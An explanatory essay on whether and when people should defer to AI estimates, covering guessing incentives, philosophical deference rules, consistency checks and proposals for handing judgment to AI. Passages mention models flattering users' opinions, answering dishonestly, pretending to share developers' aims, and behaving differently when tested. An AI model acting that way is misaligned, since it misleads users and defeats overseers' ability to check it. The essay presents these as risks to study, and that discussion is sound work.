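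Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model gets the highest average score by always guessing when it is unsure. If each wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 50% sure.

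Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Although the dates show no pattern, the model errs consistently toward overconfidence, so anyone who knows that it guesses about obscure birthdays can predict that its answers will be less reliable than they sound.

Some of this ignorance is unavoidable. Models first learn by imitating a huge collection of text, and they can't work out a rarely mentioned birthday from patterns in that text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model with only this training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could still avoid being predictably overconfident by saying that it doesn't know.

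Leading models differ widely in how often they guess on factual questions that they can't answer correctly. The testing company Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). Astra, which had the highest rate of the four, was also the model that was most accurate on a single attempt at Kelly and colleagues' exam, so greater ability evidently doesn't stop a model from guessing.

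Later training can add a bias toward the user's existing opinions. Developers often reward models for answers that human raters prefer, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that raters prefer answers that agree with them. If a model learns to give such answers, an observer who knows the user's opinion can predict the direction of its errors. The model has the same information and may be able to work out the correction, but making it would lower its reward.

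Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the gap between what a model does and what its training rewards, and the gap between what the training rewards and what the developers wanted. A more capable model should come closer to doing what its training rewards, which shrinks the first gap along with the variance. The second gap remains, because better learning doesn't change what the training rewards. Hägele and colleagues worry that this gap would then make up most of the error. They believe their own tests contained little of this second kind of bias, so the growing share of variance on hard questions doesn't show that such biases are disappearing.

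### Biases that fade once people know about them

Developers can also read these studies and try to train away the biases they measure. The large differences in guessing rates suggest that how readily a model guesses depends on choices developers can change. Claude Fable 5.2 also failed fewer than half as many of Kelly and colleagues' questions as Fable 5.1 did, although 16 of the 18 models compared were too new for the questions to have been chosen to defeat them.

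*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) used experiments from psychology to test models of increasing size and sophistication for well-known human biases. On questions about beliefs, more advanced models gave more rational answers. Arbital's argument predicts this trend, and psychologists had published research on these biases long before anyone trained the models.

On questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, the trend was the opposite. More advanced models answered more like people and less in line with expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice. A preference isn't an estimate, so it has no residual, and this result is evidence against instrumental efficiency more than epistemic efficiency. But it shows that a foreseeable departure from rationality can grow as models improve, even one that researchers have described for decades.

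Training a model on known examples of a weakness may not remove the weakness. The Go program KataGo still misjudged rings of stones after such training. Partly for this reason, Kelly and colleagues have published only 112 of their 544 questions. If later models improve on the published questions but not on the private ones, they will have learned the published examples without getting better at seeing in general.

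Such corrections change which errors remain. Developers remove a bias more readily when they know about it, can measure it and lose nothing by fixing it. The biases that last are more likely to be those that nobody has noticed, and so cannot yet predict, or those that raise a model's score or please its users. An outsider can predict the second kind by looking at what the training rewards, without knowing more about the question than the model does.

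## What unpredictable errors do and do not justify about deferring to AI

Deference means adopting another's estimate in place of your own. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes a principle of epistemic deference. He argues that a future superintelligence's beliefs would probably be more likely than ours to be true on most topics, so we should defer to its opinion "whenever feasible". He would apply this even to choosing an AI's values, since people may be confused about what they want.

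Greater accuracy isn't enough to justify full deference. In the earlier example about stars, a person whose errors were three times as large as the machine's could still improve its estimates slightly. Epistemic efficiency would justify full deference, but only if you had good reason to believe that the machine was efficient. Philosophers have worked out several rules for deferring to an adviser, which differ in how much you must first believe about the adviser.

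### Treating an adviser as an expert

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, starts with a weather forecaster to whom he defers completely. If he learns that her probability of rain is 60%, his becomes 60% too. Adapting a term from the philosopher Haim Gaifman, he says that he treats her as an expert. For any claim H about the weather, and any set of probabilities P′ that she might have,

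P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H),

where P stands for his own probabilities.

This resembles the efficiency condition E[Y | I] = A, but it describes what someone believes rather than what actually happens. A forecaster could be efficient relative to you even if you thought she was a fraud. If you are certain that she is efficient relative to you, you should adopt her probabilities. You then expect rain on 60% of the days to which she gives a 60% chance, whatever else you know about those days, so your own probability should be 60%.

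Elga points out that treating someone as an expert means deferring to both their information and their judgment. A drunk forecaster may have all the data and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. A sober one may lack a fact that you have. Suppose you have been secretly seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, gives rain a 5% chance. You should adopt the probability that she would give if she knew. Elga calls an adviser whom you treat this way a guru:

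P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X),

where X is your extra information.

The guru rule suits an AI that is efficient relative to people who have only public information. If you have private information, you can often tell it to a language model and ask again. But a model that has learned to please its users may respond to what you seem to want as well as to the information.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that you should treat your future self as an expert. Under his Reflection Principle, if you suppose that you will give rain a 25% chance tomorrow, then on that supposition you should give it 25% today. The test for predictable changes in a language model's beliefs, described earlier, applies much the same idea to a model's reasoning. The principle fails if you expect to think less clearly or to forget something. Someone who ate sushi this morning should be confident of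 it now, even if they will have forgotten it in a year.

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If a forecaster is confident that it will rain eggplants tomorrow, you should conclude that she is crazy. Even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because you can't be certain that you can recognize good advisers.

### Trust that leaves room for correction

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, proposed a weaker rule based on decisions. You trust an expert, in their sense, if you would rather make any decision using the expert's probabilities than your own. They proved that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

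E[X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t,

where E is your own expectation. So if you learn only that the expert's estimate is at least 75, yours should be at least 75 as well. Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert to be at least as accurate as you on every reasonable measure, a result for which *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) gives a simpler proof.

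The LessWrong post *local trust* shows how you can trust someone totally about one subject and still correct them. Before hearing from Alice, an excellent forecaster, you think there is a 40% chance of rain. You know she will answer 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%, and she is always right when she answers 100%. But if she answers 75%, you will raise your estimate only to 70%, because you think she is slightly overconfident when she gives that answer.

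Suppose Alice is five times as likely to answer 75% as 100%. If you learn only that her answer is at least 75%, your probability becomes (5 × 70% + 100%)/6 = 75%, which is just high enough for total trust. You would rather bet using her probabilities than your own 40%. But you would do better still by lowering her 75% to 70%, so she is not efficient relative to you, even though she forecasts rain better than you do.

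Anyone certain that an AI is efficient should also trust it totally. If E[Y | A] = A, then

E[Y | A ≥ t] = E[A | A ≥ t] ≥ t.

Alice shows that the reverse doesn't hold. Bostrom's premise, that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, is close to total trust. His conclusion, that we should adopt its opinions, requires something closer to efficiency. But total trust is enough to justify using the AI's estimate if the only alternative is your own unaided one.

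Dorst and colleagues wanted a weaker rule because experts can be unsure of their own expertise. Suppose a company runs one of two versions of an AI, and you think each is equally likely. Version A gives a 90% chance that it is version A, and version B gives an 80% chance that it is version B. If you know this and hear "90% version A", you can be certain it is version A, so you shouldn't adopt the 90%. You would still do better betting with the AI's probabilities than with your own 50%. An AI that is uncertain about itself can therefore make foreseeable errors about itself, even if it is efficient on other subjects.

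Other philosophers had suggested adopting the opinion the expert would have after learning its own opinions. Dorst and colleagues showed that this rule is too weak. Suppose the AI could be either of two versions, and each assigns an 80% probability to being the other. You could satisfy the rule even though betting with the AI's probabilities would lose every time.

### When the weaker party's beliefs add nothing

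Paul Christiano, a founding member of OpenAI's safety team, proposed a related concept called epistemic dominance in *Towards formalizing universality*. It compares two sets of beliefs, E₁ and E₂, from the viewpoint of a third, E. From that viewpoint, E₁ dominates E₂ if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

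For example, if you learn that the estimate of a quantity is about 80 under E₁ and about 30 under E₂, you should expect the quantity to be about 80. Once you know the stronger party's beliefs, the weaker party's give you no further information. If E₁ represents a machine's beliefs and E₂ represents those you would have had without it, you believe the machine is efficient relative to someone who sees both estimates.

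Christiano considered requiring the stronger party to be more accurate about every quantity, but concluded that this was impossible. Even learning a true fact will almost certainly move some estimates in the wrong direction. His definition also uses approximate facts about the estimates, such as "about 80", to avoid the kind of paradox that arose with a town that flooded exactly when no flood was forecast.

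Dominance depends on who is judging. If you know a fact, an AI can dominate from your viewpoint only if it has that information too. Christiano accepts that an AI's engineers might therefore trust it while its users, who have different beliefs, reasonably don't.

He intended the concept for almost the opposite purpose to Bostrom's. He wanted overseers, people assisted by AI, whose beliefs would dominate those of the AI they were checking. The overseers could then foresee the AI's error wherever the two disagreed. If the AI planned to trick them, someone who believed the overseers were dominant wouldn't expect the plan to work.

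### A worked case of conditional deference

Suppose an AI gives an event an 80% chance, and you would have given it 30%. You are 90% sure that the AI is efficient relative to you on questions of this kind. The simplest calculation is

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%.

This makes two assumptions that are easy to miss: that an inefficient AI's answer would tell you nothing, and that hearing the answer doesn't change your confidence in the AI. Without them, the calculation is

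p = 0.8c + (1 − c)q.

Here c is your confidence, after hearing the AI's answer, that the AI is efficient on this question, and q is the probability you would give the event if you learned that the AI wasn't efficient but had still answered 80%.

| Confidence that the AI is efficient (c) | Result if q = 10% | Result if q = 30% | Result if q = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 75% | 78% |
| 69% | 58% | 65% | 74% |
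| 50% | 45% | 55% | 70% |

An inefficient AI may still know a lot, so q could easily be 60%. It could be 10% if an inefficient AI's high answers would mostly be false alarms. It could even be above 80%, since AI forecasters have tended to stay too close to 50%. If c stays at 90%, the value of q matters little, because the result must lie between 72% and 82%.

The value of c can matter much more. On questions where you say 30%, you might expect an efficient AI to answer about 80% only one time in 20, and an inefficient AI to do so one time in five. Hearing "80%" then lowers your confidence that the AI is efficient to

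0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 69%,

and with q at 30%, your final probability is 65%.

Your own forecast limits how often you can expect an efficient AI to disagree with it strongly. If you think 30% is right given what you know, you should expect an efficient AI's answers on such questions to average 30%. It can answer 80% or higher on no more than three in eight of them, because otherwise the average would exceed 30%.

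The limit is much stricter for outrageous claims. Suppose you think there is a one-in-a-million chance that it will rain eggplants. An efficient AI could put the chance at 80% or more at most once in 800,000 such cases. If an inefficient AI would do so once in 1,000, an answer of 80% should reduce your confidence in the AI's efficiency from 90% to about 1%. You should then put the chance of eggplants below 1%, which is still thousands of times your original estimate. So Elga's advice about eggplants is compatible with being nearly certain beforehand that the adviser is an expert.

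Unpredictable errors don't justify dismissing the AI whenever it disagrees with you. If you are 90% confident that it is right before hearing its answer, your confidence afterward must average 90% across the answers you might hear. So if surprising answers lower your confidence, less surprising ones must raise it. Elga describes a similar mistake with an epistemic peer, an adviser whose judgment you consider as good as your own. It would be absurd to list your disagreements, assume that your peer made most of the mistakes, and conclude that you are the better judge.

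### What efficiency does and doesn't support

If you are confident that an AI is efficient relative to you, you should not correct its estimates. For example, if you think the AI has overestimated the amount of hydrogen in a star, you should accept its estimate even if your argument still seems good to you. You can show the AI your argument and see whether its estimate changes.

An efficient AI's estimate may still be far from the truth. Suppose the AI gives a dam a 50% chance of failing in the next storm. People who defer to it should be just as uncertain and prepare for both outcomes. They may also want to send an engineer to inspect the dam, because they can't improve the estimate with the information they already have, but new information could improve it.

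Even if an AI is efficient relative to you, someone else may be able to do better. If a specialist who has seen the AI's answer still gives the dam a 20% chance of failing, you have learned something you didn't know when you judged the AI efficient. Whether to move depends on whether the AI is also efficient relative to the specialist.

An AI's efficiency in one domain is weak evidence of its efficiency in another. Bostrom's principle covers a superintelligence's beliefs on "most" topics, but a person with a particular question has to know whether its topic is included. Questions about what people ought to value are especially difficult. Efficiency concerns estimates, so it gives no reason to adopt an AI's preferences. Even if questions about values have true answers, nobody can check the AI's answers by waiting to see what happens.

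The AI's statements may also differ from its beliefs, as when the hospital machine asked for extra beds because shortages were costly. Christiano's method finds out what a question-answering system believes by asking it, and he acknowledges that this doesn't work if the system answers dishonestly. If an AI tries to mislead people, having efficient beliefs will help it predict which false statements they would accept.

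Accurate answers can still mislead people about what to do. An adviser could correctly estimate the cost of a bridge and never mention that a ferry would be cheaper. Efficiency applies to the estimates an AI gives, but which estimates it gives depends on its goals.

Dorst and colleagues compare deference to giving an expert power of attorney, but in their mathematics the expert supplies only the probabilities, and the decision maximizes the value of the outcome to you. The comparison therefore doesn't by itself justify letting a trusted AI make decisions, since an AI with its own goals could use the same probabilities to choose something you would hate. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing trust to an AI from handing it decisions, either of which can happen without the other. A government could believe an AI's forecasts and keep every decision for itself, or it could let an AI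 that nobody trusts run a system because rivals are doing the same.

### How anyone could tell that an AI is efficient

People can test whether an AI's errors are unpredictable, because efficiency only prevents them from foreseeing the direction of the errors. Once the truth is known, they can measure the errors, look for a pattern, and check whether it predicts the errors on new questions. This evidence is hard to get if people can't spot the errors.

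In the worked case, the most useful record would cover past questions on which the AI answered about 80% and you would have said about 30%. If 80% of those events happened, your disagreement gave no reason to change the AI's answer. If only 65% happened, lowering the AI's answer would make it more accurate when you disagree this strongly. With 100 independent questions, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points, so you could distinguish these two cases fairly well. An overall accuracy score couldn't distinguish them, because it would also include the questions on which you and the AI agreed.

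Track records are much worse at ruling out rare failures. An AI that makes a disastrous mistake on 1% of questions still has about a 5% chance of answering 300 in a row without one. If an opponent can choose the questions, as the program that attacked KataGo could choose its moves, even a far longer record may be weak evidence of how the AI will do in the cases that matter.

The record also has to come from questions like the new one, and such a record is hard to build when answers take decades to arrive. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 proposal from an AI safety organization, lists several reasons why tests of an AI's behavior can also be misleading. The AI may pretend to share its developers' aims, or behave differently because it notices it is being tested. Someone may have tampered with its training data, or may later take control of it with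 malicious inputs.

Some checks can reveal a model's errors before anyone knows the correct answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes tests for answers that people can't verify, such as a chess program's evaluation of a position or a forecast of a future event. The tester asks the model several questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then checks whether the model's answers have the same relation. Models failed some checks on every kind of task in the paper.

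For example, suppose an AI gives one candidate a 60% chance of winning a two-person election and the other a 50% chance. Exactly one of them will win, so the forecasts are too high by 10 percentage points in total. Without knowing anything about politics, you can lower each forecast by 5 points, to 55% and 45%. If the first candidate wins, the sum of the two squared errors falls from 0.41 to 0.405. If the second wins, it falls from 0.61 to 0.605. This improves the forecasts whoever wins, so the AI wasn't efficient relative to you.

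Consistency checks can show that an AI is inefficient but not that it is efficient. An AI that gave both candidates a 50% chance in every election would always pass, and so would one with a detailed but mistaken theory of politics.

People can also look at how an AI reaches its answers. Christiano notes that two programs might produce identical estimates, one by careful calculation and the other from numbers someone wrote in by hand. You might reasonably trust only the first. Evidence about the method can support trust on questions with no track record, provided people understand why the method should work there.

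A failed search for errors is also evidence, but its strength depends on who looked and how hard. Go players used KataGo for years without noticing that it misjudged rings of stones. Searching with other AI systems would help, except with mistakes they share with the system they are checking.

### Whether an authority's judgment should replace your reasons

Philosophers have debated a similar question about human experts. In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, Linda Zagzebski argued for what she calls preemption, the view that if you recognize that an authority believes something, that fact should replace your other reasons for or against believing it, not just add to them.

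The main argument for preemption is that if your doctor is right more often than you are, any compromise between your opinions risks making you less accurate. The star example showed that being right more often isn't enough, but the argument is sound if the authority is efficient relative to you. It also has some force if you can't tell how much weight your own judgment deserves, because giving it none may be the best policy you can reliably follow.

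In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Christoph Jäger thinks preemption works especially badly when you and the authority already agree. Suppose you have worked through a proof and understand why a theorem is true, and a famous mathematician also believes the theorem. Under preemption, you would believe it because she does and no longer because of the proof, though your answer would be no less accurate. Efficiency doesn't answer this objection, because it concerns only the accuracy of estimates and not whether people understand them.

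In *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), Jennifer Lackey argues that experts are advisers whose opinions we should weigh along with our other evidence. She worries that preemption, which means replacing our own reasons with an authority's, could trap people who have learned to trust a corrupt authority, since they would have set aside the reasons that might have made them doubt it. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, she argues that no general policy is right, whether it is always to add an authority's reasons to our own or always to replace ours with them.

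Defenders of preemption have to explain what you should do if a doctor whose advice has always been good tells you to take 4,000 pills a day. *Preemptive Authority* replies that people can reject some outrageous expert judgments without giving up preemption, but shouldn't reject all of them, because some are true. Quantum mechanics, for example, would have sounded outrageous to most people in 1850. The eggplant calculation gives a similar answer. A sufficiently strange claim is strong evidence that something has gone wrong with the adviser, but how strong depends on how often a working adviser would make such a claim.

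### Whether an AI can be an authority

Lange (2025) applies this debate to AI in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. He thinks some AI systems could qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities" because they are reliable and know more than their users about a subject. But he rejects preemption for them, since a user may wrongly assume that an accurate AI has already considered everything the user knows. An AI's mistakes can also be harder to recognize than a person's, because the AI may not hesitate or give reasons a user can follow.

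Lange proposes that users should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

Each of these is also a way an AI might fail to be efficient relative to its user. Lange describes his view as treating an AI's output as an addition to the user's reasons, but his rule is to defer when none of the four situations applies. In those cases his view differs little from preemption, except that the user keeps thinking about the question to notice when the rule stops applying.

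Lange warns that doctors, lawyers and engineers who always defer to an AI may lose the skill to notice its mistakes. Efficiency is relative to an observer, so an AI that hasn't improved could still become efficient relative to a hospital's doctors because they had forgotten how to correct it. The absence of successful corrections would then be evidence that the doctors had become less skilled.

Since Lange wrote, AI systems that display their reasoning have become common. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that displayed reasoning can make it harder for users to judge when to defer, because it encourages them to see the AI as humanlike, to assume that its thinking is better than theirs, and to defer to it. The paper holds that legitimate authority depends instead on a sufficient understanding of what the particular technology does.

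Others doubt that an AI can have authority at all. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that high predictive accuracy doesn't give an AI genuine expertise, and rejects the view that people are obliged to rely on an accurate system. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) answer a similar objection by the philosopher Boisseau. They say the comparison with experts was meant to show only that an AI can be a source of authority and trust, and that an AI could be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

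This dispute matters less when you are deciding whether to adopt a number than when you need the adviser to explain itself, recognize that a question is outside its competence, or take responsibility for the answer. A thermometer has no expertise, but you should usually accept its reading over your own guess about the temperature.

### Proposals for handing judgments to AI

Lange thinks few current AI systems would easily meet his standards. The closest are narrow ones, such as programs that read medical images, if researchers have tested them rigorously and doctors have a way to question unusual results. In such domains, people can learn fairly soon whether the AI was right.

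The Redwood Research proposal considers a much larger transfer of judgment, in which AI systems would do almost all the work of building their successors, managing the risks from AI and making strategic decisions. Many of these tasks are very hard to check, so the AI would need good judgment even where it gets little or no feedback. According to the proposal, handing over this work in a rush would be extremely risky and having more time would be much better, but developers may not have that choice.

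Redwood Research suggests aiming for an AI whose knowledge, judgment and wisdom are competitive with those of top human experts in safety research. It doesn't require the AI to be efficient relative to people. It acknowledges that these experts disagree strongly about important questions, but guesses that their level is good enough, partly because AI systems could investigate many approaches at once. The AI would then work on making its successors wiser and more trustworthy, so the first version wouldn't have to be perfect.

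Bostrom's principle gives more reason to defer to an AI the more capable it is. For the first transfer of work to AI, Redwood Research instead recommends choosing an AI only slightly more capable than the work requires. A weaker AI is less likely to be secretly working against its developers, and people can check its work more easily. The proposal includes a guess that a well-chosen first AI would have more than a 90% chance of managing the risks if it had a modest lead over rivals, such as one month. But most of the proposal assumes people have already made sure the AI isn't deceiving them.

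The proposal also allows people to hand over some tasks and keep others. If an AI's research were trustworthy but its strategic choices weren't, people could keep making those choices until a later AI did better. Humans would also keep control of long-term decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. An AI chosen this way would probably still make some errors that people could foresee, so people would have reason to keep looking for such errors after the transfer.
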